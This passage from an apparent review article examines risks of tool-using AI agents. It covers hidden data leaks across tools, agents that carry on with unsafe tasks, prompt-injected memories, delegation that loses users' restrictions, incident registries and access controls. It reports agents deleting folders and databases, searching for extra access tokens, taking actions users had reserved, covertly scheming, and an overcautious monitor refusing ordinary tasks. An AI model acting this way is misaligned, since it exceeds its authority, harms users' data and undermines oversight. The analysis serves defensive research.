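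Reading each tool's code separately can miss leaks that happen only when the tools are used together. In one example, the first tool stores an access key in shared memory, the second writes the shared memory to a log, and the third uploads the log to an outside debugging service that never needed the key.

ACaM first maps the agent's control loop, its tools and every channel that can carry data, such as files, network connections and shared variables. It labels each channel public, internal or secret and traces where secret data can go. It separately traces whether untrusted data can reach the model. ACaM then records 19 standard properties for each part of the agent, such as whether the part reads secrets or runs generated code.

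Conventional program analysis determines most of these properties. A language model determines those that depend on what the code means, such as whether a test of a user's role protects a privileged action, but it can't change the program analysis's findings. Some of a tool's properties depend on other tools. For example, a tool that uploads shared memory leaks a secret only if another tool has put one there. ACaM resolves these dependencies in repeated passes until nothing changes, then searches the resulting map for dangerous paths.

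Nobody can know in advance which tools the model will call, or in what order, so ACaM assumes the worst case. It estimates what any plan could do with these tools, including paths an agent may never take.

Santra and colleagues compared ACaM's output with their own annotations of 24 agents, 10 of them unmodified and 14 of them variants in which they had planted hidden leaks. ACaM scored 98.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and falsely reported properties. Program analysis alone scored 93.4%, and language models alone scored 81.4%, even with the best of 12 set-ups chosen for each agent. For reconstructing the planted leaks, ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1, against 0.903 for the best approach using only a language model. The language models usually identified the secret and where it left the system, but they failed to give the full path between the two in 40% of cases, compared with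 7% for ACaM.

In 43 unmodified agents from GitHub, ACaM found 123 paths that could run untrusted code or expose credentials, and the researchers manually confirmed that each exists in the code. It also found about 1,800 other paths, mostly openings for prompt injection, and a separate AI agent checked these. The researchers built working attacks for ten of the findings and ran them on local copies. Two of these attacks ran the attacker's code while the agent was starting up, before the model had chosen an action, so better planning could not have prevented them.

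The planted leaks may be easier to find than leaks an attacker has disguised, which ACaM doesn't claim to detect. ACaM also handles only Python and can't inspect tools whose code runs on someone else's server. But for a developer with access to the code, ACaM is a better basis for listing an agent's capabilities than the tools' descriptions.

### Agents that carry on regardless

ACaM shows what a plan could do, but Shayegani and colleagues studied what agents choose to do when a sensible assistant would stop. They call the tendency to continue "blind goal-directedness", where an agent pursues the user's goal even if doing so is unsafe, infeasible or unreasonable in context.

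The benchmark has 90 tasks in three equal groups. In the first, the instruction looks harmless but the context makes it harmful. For example, a user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the agent sends the whole document, including private notes. In the second group, the instruction is ambiguous. A user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often pick one by its name and delete all the files. The third group has contradictory or impossible goals, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone permission to read and change them. These examples show a privacy loss, an integrity failure and a weakness that could lead to a security incident, all without an attacker.

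Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the agents on average showed an intention to pursue the bad goal in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. In *Blind Ambition*, the university's account of the study, Danelski (2026) describes the 41.3% as how often the agents caused damage. That slightly overstates the result, because the measure counts undesired actions completed in a virtual machine, whether or not they caused damage.

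The share of tasks in which a model had bad intentions ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Two small models had bad intentions in more than 84% of tasks but completed only about a fifth of them, apparently because they weren't capable of completing more. A more capable model with the same tendency would do more harm.

These rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. The researchers refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, and newer models have replaced all nine models tested. A language model judged the results, though it agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

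Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, found the same problem in somewhat newer models. They wrote 300 tasks with harmless instructions, some of which led the agent to phishing pages or deceptive pop-ups. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%. They ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any of the runs was harmful, so these figures are higher than the chance of harm in a single run. When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered once they had started a task.

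Ding and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on planning. They put Claude 4.5 Sonnet in a team where GPT-5 divided each task into subtasks and Claude carried them out on the screen. The rate of harm rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. To find out why, they retested Claude alone on 43 tasks that it had previously refused when working alone but carried out in the team. They gave it either the user's original request or the full list of subtasks. Claude caused harm in 27.9% of tasks with the original request and 79.1% with the list.

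The model and its tools were the same in both conditions, so the plan's wording accounts for the difference. A request to install an update from a suspicious email looks like phishing, but "open the attachment" and "run the file" look like routine steps. The researchers chose these 43 tasks because they showed a contrast, so the effect is probably smaller on tasks in general. Still, the result is good evidence that a plan can make harm more likely by hiding what the steps are for.

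### How memory carries an error into later sessions

An agent without memory usually doesn't carry a mistake into later sessions unless it has changed a file or a database. An agent with long-term memory saves facts, preferences or lessons and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that saves the instruction as a preference might also leak every later invoice, even when the email is no longer in its prompt.

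They tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. They added one malicious instruction to a tool's result in the first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks. The instruction affected at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. Four of the five systems saved some form of the instruction almost every time, so the difference came mainly from what the systems later retrieved and whether the agent acted on it. When the researchers rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system, the range rose to 30.1%–71.0%.

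In a harder test, the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The attacker's instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system, because it competed with everything else in memory. New agents with little history may therefore be at higher risk than the averages indicate. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all save false memories from malicious content, so the problem isn't limited to research software.

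Ordinary errors also persist in memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about long conversations, and deliberately distorted some of the records in its memory. This raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 80% of the distorted records were still there at the end. The agent cited the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. Such answers are hard to catch because each seems to have proper evidence behind it.

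Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not get rid of it, because the agent can derive it again from its own history. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which an agent saves a faulty rule, follows it in later tasks and then derives new rules from the records of those tasks. To break the loop, they kept the records but had the agent write fresh guidance for each new task and discard it afterwards. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The gain doesn't prove that the loop had been lowering performance, and they call their evidence for it only "consistent with error reproduction". Memory also helped more often than it hurt, so removing it altogether would lose that benefit.

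### How delegation spreads errors

Delegation lets errors spread between agents. For example, one agent can misread a result and report it to another, which treats the report as fact and acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Someone who looks only at the agent that took the harmful action may therefore blame the wrong one.

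Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. In their model, β is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from another agent's message, δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. A false claim grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. For five agents that all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. With the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to a decentralised network, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, β × ρ is 1.48, about sixty times δ. The rule is less helpful for a one-way chain of agents, where ρ is zero but the claim can still reach the last agent.

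In fitted results for four network layouts, between 82% and 100% of agents ended up relying on a single planted error. The agents corrected one another far less than advocates of agent teams usually assume. A layer that traced where claims came from and intervened in the messages stopped the error from taking over in at least 89% of runs.

### How delegation spreads permissions

An agent that delegates a task may pass on its access without passing on the user's restrictions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a lead agent summarises the user's request, gives a subagent part of the summary, and lets it call tools with a credential that doesn't identify the user. A subagent asked only to summarise a document may then also be able to change it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks a permission can also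 send a request to one that has it, and the second agent may assume that someone has approved the request.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users' restrictions get lost in this way. Each of its 600 office tasks includes work the agents should do and actions the user has reserved for approval. For example, agents may prepare a batch of payments but not issue them without approval. The agents have the tools for both, and there is no attacker. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Hierarchies, where supervisors pass work down to other agents, did so in 2.7% of tasks with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1%, but they completed only about 86% of tasks, compared with 97% for hierarchies.

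Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the underlying model matters as well as coordination, although they attribute the failure to coordination and not to the model. A team with a strong lead agent and weaker subagents took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for a team made up entirely of the strong model. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handovers, so depth alone may not explain the increase.

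The most effective remedy tested was to compare every pending tool call with the user's original request. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model and lowered the completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a formal list of permissions down the chain worked much worse, because it blocked necessary work and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points.

In July 2026, a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home folder. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the files, which the user's request had never authorised.

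### When planning reduces harm

Planning can also make an agent safer if the plan includes a point where the agent asks or checks. Shayegani and colleagues instructed agents to pause before each step and consider whether to continue. The share of tasks in which the agent showed a bad intention fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. Most of the other models improved less, and one small model got slightly worse. Similarly, among the coding agents that Qu and colleagues tested, the product that stopped to ask overstepped least often.

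The size of the steps a lead agent delegates also affects how often it refuses risky tasks. Ding and colleagues varied how finely a lead agent divided 80 such tasks. It refused 15 when it had to describe the whole job in one piece and 5 when it handed out tiny steps. Writing down the whole plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, apparently made the danger easier for the model to detect. With larger steps, the lead agent also sometimes replaced a harmful subtask with a safe one or stopped before an irreversible step, which it never did with the smallest steps.

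Too much checking can make an agent less useful. Ding and colleagues tested a monitor that reviews each step and can rewrite the agent's reasoning. It cut one agent's rate of harm from 100% to 24% on 50 difficult tasks, but the agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks.

Agents also don't always stop when they notice a problem. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' tests, a model wrote that a change to file permissions was insecure, named a safer setting and made the insecure change anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 29 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents whose lead keeps a record of progress. In 90% of the runs, the agents had evidence that contradicted their error but didn't use it. In 41%, the system detected a problem but didn't respond effectively.

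## How common are risky actions, and what do incident records show?

Most of the failures described so far come from tests designed to provoke them or from accidents that somebody chose to publish, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. To calculate a rate, researchers need the number of harmful events and the number of occasions on which one could have happened, which epidemiologists call exposure. They have partial exposure figures and several collections of incidents, but the two cover different sets of agents.

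### How often agents act

Stein has the broadest data on exposure, covering 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, and human reviewers agreed with 81% of its labels. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. Among tools published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. This was mainly because tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer became more popular.

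"Use" here means downloads, because Stein could not observe tool calls. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a developer installs a calendar server with nine tools for reading appointments and one for deleting them, the deletion tool counts as much as each of the others, even if no agent ever calls it. Downloads can also understate use, because one download can lead to thousands of calls, and an agent that reaches a server over the internet may not need a download. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies use every day.

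The 65% figure also depends on weighting by downloads, since only 36% of published tools are action tools. But the number of accidents depends more on how much action tools are used than on their share of use. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, so downloads of action tools would have grown about 175-fold even if their share had stayed the same. Downloads are a poor measure of how often tools are called, but this much growth is good evidence that agents now have far more opportunities to change things.

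Many of those changes are minor, because a tool that edits a text file counts as an action tool. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used an American survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations, such as administering computer systems. Finance is an exception and has many action tools for high-stakes jobs. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An occupation is only a rough guide to what a tool does. Stein found, for example, that medical tools tend to process images rather than authorise prescriptions.

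### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. Anthropic had Claude classify each call. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

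The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in this sample alone. It is not a rate of harm, because most irreversible actions probably do what the user wanted, and a reversible action can still do damage if nobody notices the mistake in time.

The share of calls that are irreversible also differs from the share of tasks that include such a call. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a task with 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so the real figure is likely lower. Anthropic couldn't check, because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into a single task. For the same reason, it judged each action in isolation and could not detect harm that builds up over several steps.

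Using a model to classify calls is a particular problem when the events are rare. If Claude wrongly marked just 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be mistakes. Irreversible calls that it wrongly marked as reversible would be counted in the 99.2%. Anthropic's staff compared Claude's classifications with internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

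Those checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true share of calls with a person involved is therefore probably below 73%. Claude also couldn't tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations. Anthropic is describing the use of its own product, but it disclosed most of these problems itself.

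By Claude's classification, humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. An average across all calls can therefore overstate the oversight of agents working on the most complex tasks.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) pairs 269 destructive MCP tools with 41 open-source programs that run agents, and finds that the default settings in most combinations don't force a person to approve the tool's use. Some MCP servers request confirmation themselves, but not every program shows the request to the user. Even if every program did, 69.1% of the combinations would still run without enforced approval, because most destructive tools never request confirmation.

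This is consistent with Anthropic's 80%. Anthropic counted calls that agents actually made, and it included any safeguard, such as restricted permissions. *When Neither Side Confirms* covers only human approval and counts possible combinations, many of which may be rare in practice. A company can also change the default settings. Together, the results suggest that protection depends heavily on what each developer or user has set up.

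### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), a count of incidents is an unreliable measure of danger because it mixes at least three things: the number of times people use AI systems, the rate of harm per use, and the share of harms that get recorded. In a simple formula, the number of recorded incidents is the product of these three. If a database grows from 100 incidents a year to 200, agents may have become twice as dangerous, but there may instead be twice as many users, or journalists may be paying twice as much attention.

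An event enters a public database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI caused it, keeps a record and reports it, and the database's maintainers pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of the remaining events passed each of these six steps, one event in 64 would enter the database.

The filters also make some harms more likely to be recorded than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include sudden, dramatic harm to well-resourced people who speak English, and to miss harm that is slow or widely spread. The databases therefore probably understate silent data corruption and unnoticed privacy losses relative to data deletions.

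*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued goals that conflicted with those of its users or developers, or showed related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone is unlikely to explain the increase. But the paper has no figures for how many more people were using agents by March, so the harm per use may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

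Insurers need an estimate of exposure more urgently than most researchers do, because they can't set a sensible price without one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing an index of public incidents with an index of AI usage. The ratio can suggest whether incidents are growing faster than use, but not how likely a particular company's agent is to delete a database. A bias in either index also biases the ratio.

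### How the Agent Incident Registry works

*The Agent Incident Registry* is more useful than most collections because it separates realised harm from demonstrations. It drew 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a supporting word-for-word quotation from at least one retrieved source. The registry sets aside another 52 leads that didn't meet this standard.

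One curator assigned or settled the original labels. A second person checked every record but could see those labels, so the check helps to catch slips but doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree. A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be inaccurate in some details.

The labels cover who acted, whether a real party suffered harm, and how the event became public. Of the 487 records, 202 describe events in actual use, of which 110 were attacks or attempted attacks and 92 were failures without an attacker. A real party suffered harm in 179 of the 202. The other 285 records are demonstrations by researchers and vulnerabilities disclosed by researchers or vendors, and only 5 of them involved harm to a real party.

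The main analysis covers only the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. It excludes cases where a person acted on bad advice, as at Meta, and cases where an attacker targeted the AI system. Of these records, 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

The share of records with realised harm depends on how many demonstrations researchers publish, so it doesn't show how often agent failures cause harm. One security site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm. Without that site, the share would rise from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it would be 40%.

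A different rule for including records can change the result even more. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) presents 695 incidents from two public repositories, and it includes only cases in which the agent caused an actual failure or harm. Its share of incidents with failure or harm is therefore 100%, and comparing that with the registry's 24% would show only that the two sources have different inclusion rules.

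Counts by company are just as easy to misread. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 24 of them from public documents. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, supplied 21 of those 24. This probably reflects Anthropic's willingness to publish more than how its models compare with others. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* website warns that counts track who publishes incidents rather than who gets attacked.

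### Failures without an attacker

Of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, 87 caused real harm. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the agent to publish. The InjecAgent benchmark does not test for such failures, because every case in it involves an attacker's instructions. An agent could resist all of those instructions and still delete a customer's files by mistake.

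However, the registry also covers physical systems that don't use generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles, and its totals imply that 44 of the 92 failures involved these. In another 10, the system did not take the harmful action itself. In the remaining 38, a generative AI system acted without an attacker's influence, and 34 of those failures caused harm.

People have little reason to report a mistake that they caught early, so the figure of 87 out of 92 doesn't mean that an agent's mistakes cause harm 95% of the time.

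### The apparent effect of autonomy

At first glance, more autonomous agents appear more harmful in the registry's records. The curator labelled each record's level of autonomy by the most independent action in the event, regardless of how the product was advertised. EchoLeak counts as an assistant incident because Copilot was answering a user's question. The Replit deletion counts as semi-autonomous because the agent ran several commands without separate approval, but within a task the user had given it. A bot that continuously chose and published posts by itself counts as fully autonomous.

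The table shows the 336 records in the main analysis. Field events are attacks or attempts in actual use and failures without an attacker.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | With realised harm | Field events | Field events with realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 |
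| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 |

The share of records with harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but the share that are field events rises almost identically, from 8% to 56%. Field events usually involve harm at every level of autonomy, while research and disclosure records almost never do. The overall share with harm is bound to be low for assistants because 76 of their 83 records come from research or disclosure, compared with only 26 of 59 for fully autonomous systems.

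The steep rise disappears if every level is given the same proportion of field events as the 336 records overall, which is 28%. Among assistants, 6 of 7 field events and 1 of 76 other records involved harm, so their adjusted rate is 0.28 × 6/7 + 0.72 × 1/76, or about 25%. The same calculation gives 28% for copilots that need approval, 22% for semi-autonomous systems and 31% for fully autonomous ones. The registry's team made a similar adjustment to all 487 records, using four routes to publication instead of two groups, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% for the four levels in the same order.

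These adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, they will also produce more field events, so giving every level of autonomy the same share of field events would remove part of the real effect. But autonomous systems could have more field events for other reasons, such as researchers preferring to test popular assistants or companies using autonomous agents more heavily. The records are consistent with all of these explanations. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how many agents of each kind were in use, what work they were doing, and for how long.

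The figures for copilots are especially weak because they include only two field events. They also can't be used to measure how much harm is prevented by requiring users to approve commands. Suppose users refuse nine dangerous commands and approve a tenth by mistake. The refusals leave no public record, but the tenth command may enter the registry as an incident with harm. Every recorded field event would then be harmful, even though the approval step prevented 90% of the harm.

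### The missing information about tools

The registry's field for the tools an agent could use is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. The team also left the agent's authority, the reversibility of its actions and the size of financial losses out of its analysis, because too few sources described them. In 390 records, the sources didn't establish whether a safeguard had worked.

The registry's most important gap for anyone trying to link capabilities to harms is that a record may show what an agent did without showing which tools and permissions it had. For example, a record may make clear that an agent deleted a database, but not whether it used a narrow database tool or a shell, whether its permissions went beyond the task, or whether a more limited tool would have prevented the loss.

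Even a complete list of the tools each agent had would not show which tools make harm more likely. Researchers would also need to know which tools were available to agents that caused no trouble, and no incident database collects this. Suppose that 50 of 60 agents that deleted data had a shell. This would not be evidence that shells are dangerous if 90% of agents doing similar work had one, because shells would then be slightly less common among the agents that deleted data.

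Incident records are limited mainly by what companies and users publish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes don't provide enough information to understand incidents involving agents. Users often describe what was lost and which product they were using, but not the agent's full configuration. Some tech companies have proposed a framework for sharing incident details (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026).

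### Cyera's 188 cases

Cyera, a data-security company, counted about twice as many failures without an attacker as the registry did. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and group the reports, then reviewed them manually. They verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses and describe 188 of them as harm that an AI system caused in a company's live systems without an attacker.

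Cyera's larger count is consistent with the registry's 92 because Cyera also drew on user discussions and GitHub fault reports, which include small incidents that never reach the news. For example, one user reported asking Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, but the agent instead moved almost the whole available balance, about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked currency, into another of the user's accounts. Cyera and the registry share some sources, including the AI Incident Database, so adding their counts would probably count some events twice.

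Cyera's definition of harm by an agent also seems looser. Halamish and Tokarev include an AI customer service system at Sears that exposed 3.7 million customer records, but they attribute exposures of this kind to badly configured storage or access controls. The privacy loss was serious, but it is not clear that an agent's actions caused it.

The breakdown of the 188 cases is unreliable. Halamish and Tokarev report 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, possibly because some cases belong to more than one category, but the paper gives no explanation. Their text also lists 19 cases of financial harm and 23 of hidden corruption, while their chart shows 10 and 29. Deleted data or code is the most common type of damage in both, with 65 cases in the text and 69 in the chart. As with the 290 reports that Zhong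 and colleagues studied, this may be partly because deletions are easy to notice.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies giving agents more freedom to work unattended, not to new models. That is plausible, but they don't compare the number of cases with the number of agents in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. More users would produce more accidents even if each agent had the same permissions as before.

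Both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. The registry's team works for Anaconda, which sells security products for agents, and the team declares this conflict of interest in its paper. Anaconda (2026) announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security company whose name is on the registry's website. Cyera recommends that companies extend their data-security controls to agents, which would create demand for products like its own. Halamish and Tokarev also write that their recommended controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but they report no test of this.

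These interests could affect which events the companies look for and how they label borderline cases. The interests matter less for individual registry records, since each links to a source that readers can check. The registry's team also refuses to estimate failure rates or rank vendors, although alarming figures might help sell security products.

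## Why might actions need stricter access control than answers?

Public incident records rarely show which tools and permissions an agent had, so they can't settle how strictly developers should control its actions. The case for stricter control depends more on how actions differ from answers. It has four premises:

- An action usually takes effect before a person reviews it.
- Nobody can undo some of these effects.
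- The agent acts with someone else's authority.
- Instructions don't reliably stop the model from making mistakes.

Developers should therefore enforce limits outside the model, for example in the harness, the operating system or the service that the agent calls. A read-only login prevents an agent from deleting a database even if the model ignores an instruction in its prompt. The exceptions to each premise help to show which actions need the strictest limits.

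### Review before and after the effect

An agent that can post letters may send one before anyone has read it. The deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds, which left no realistic chance to step in. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that agents can act too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it causes harm.

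Developers can require an agent to get a person's approval before it acts. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions therefore take effect without human review only when an agent runs without such a check, and some controls work by adding one.

### Most actions are reversible

Only 0.8% of the API calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. If an agent edits a draft and the user has the previous version, a mistake takes a few minutes to fix. Strict control of every action would slow down a lot of harmless work to prevent a few serious losses.

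It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which looks like a reversible edit, but it couldn't put the customer back. According to IMDA, a change may also be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

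A case study in the Singapore framework describes how Dayos, a company that automates office software, set limits on an agent that handles requests to its IT department. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

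Dayos counts requests for access among the fully reversible 60%, which is questionable. The company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't take back what the person read in the meantime. The requester confirms the agent's solution and a reviewer later audits a sample, but neither step would necessarily stop someone from getting access they shouldn't have. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the tiers work.

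As a rough rule, reviewing an action is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *c* is the time one review takes, with *L* and *c* both measured in working time. Suppose one action in 1,000 is a mistake, reviewers catch half of the mistakes, and each review takes ten seconds. Review is then worthwhile only if a typical mistake would take more than 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, to repair. Fixing a draft takes much less time than that, but rebuilding a customer database takes much more. The objection is therefore a good reason not to review every action, but not a reason to reject strict limits on the few actions that could cause large losses.

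### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

An agent acts with permissions that somebody else gave it, through either its user's login or one that a company created for it. This creates the confused-deputy problem, in which a person with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to do something the person couldn't do directly.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that manages a company's purchasing. The company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions again. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because the agent is allowed to do both, and the records show only the actions of a trusted agent.

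Even without a break-in, an ordinary employee could use a company-wide agent to get a confidential file they aren't allowed to see. To prevent this, the service that holds the file has to check the employee's permissions as well as the agent's. IMDA recommends that users not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because the agent may keep using an outdated approval.

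A prompt injection can cause the same problem even when the agent has only the user's permissions. Suppose a stranger sends the user an email containing instructions for the user's assistant to forward the inbox to the stranger. The stranger has no right to read the inbox, but the user does, so the permission check allows the assistant's request. The developer therefore also has to apply least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that is summarizing the inbox doesn't need permission to forward email.

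### Why instructions are not enough

Clear instructions help, as Qu and colleagues found, but users rarely foresee everything an agent might do. Anthropic gives examples based on its internal records of agents exceeding their instructions. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project, and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. In another, an agent whose login failed began searching the computer for other access tokens. These users had not told the agents to leave the server or tokens alone, probably because it hadn't occurred to them.

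Better models may guess users' intentions more accurately, but they can't follow an instruction that the harness has dropped from the prompt. IMDA therefore prefers limits that work the same way every time. If an agent should not use a tool, the developer should make the tool unavailable rather than just tell the agent to avoid it.

A limit outside the model can fail too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had started in an environment without direct internet access. But engineers can test external limits separately from the model, and these limits don't depend on how the model interprets a request.

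### Harm from answers and from reading

A false answer can do as much damage as a mistaken action. At Meta, an employee followed an agent's bad advice and exposed company data. People can check an answer before acting on it, but they might not check it.

Access control does little to prevent bad answers, because a model that is allowed to write text can write something false. Developers need other methods, such as checking facts against sources. The case for stricter access control on actions therefore doesn't imply that answers need less care. The distinction between answers and actions also depends on what software does with the answer. In EchoLeak, displaying Copilot's answer was enough to leak private data. If a program acts on an answer before a person sees it, the answer needs the same limits as an action.

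A stronger objection to strictly controlling only changes is that reading can also cause harm that cannot be undone. Zhong and colleagues point out that a leaked password "cannot be unread". Its owner can at least replace it, which is impossible with a medical history. In this respect, reading a confidential record can be riskier than overwriting a file that has a backup.

A developer can restrict what an agent reads, what it sends out, or both. In its automatic mode, Claude Code can read files without a further check, but a second model examines most commands, web requests and uses of outside tools. This lets the agent explore a project freely, but the checks protect private data only if they cover every way the agent could send it out. If the task doesn't need the data, restricting access to it is safer. The strictest limits should therefore apply to effects that are hard to undo, including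 disclosure, not just to tools that change things.

### The main controls

Each of the common controls limits some harms and leaves others possible.

| Control | How it works | Harm it mainly limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools | The agent gets a tool that reads mail but can't send it | Unwanted messages, deletions and changes | Misuse of the remaining functions |
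| Read-only credentials | The service refuses any change made with this login | Deleted or corrupted data | Private data leaks |
| Short-lived credentials | The login expires when the task ends | Break-ins and mistakes with old or stolen keys | Misuse during the task |
| Separate test and production systems | The agent works on a copy and has no login for the live system | Loss of live data | Faulty work reaches customers on release |
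| Approval before consequential actions | A person must agree to a payment or deletion | Costly or irreversible mistakes | People approve requests they haven't understood |
| Sandbox | The operating system limits the files and networks that a program can reach | Damage and leaks outside the sandbox | Damage to files inside it |
| Staging with undo | Changes wait in a separate layer until the user accepts them | Deleted or overwritten files | Leaks, and changes on other computers |

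At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with a token that Crane had created to manage web domains. Any one of three controls would have prevented this, even if the other two had failed: making the token expire when he finished that job, limiting it to managing domains, or requiring a person to approve the deletion of any live database. GovTech's ARC Framework attaches similar controls to the risks in its register.

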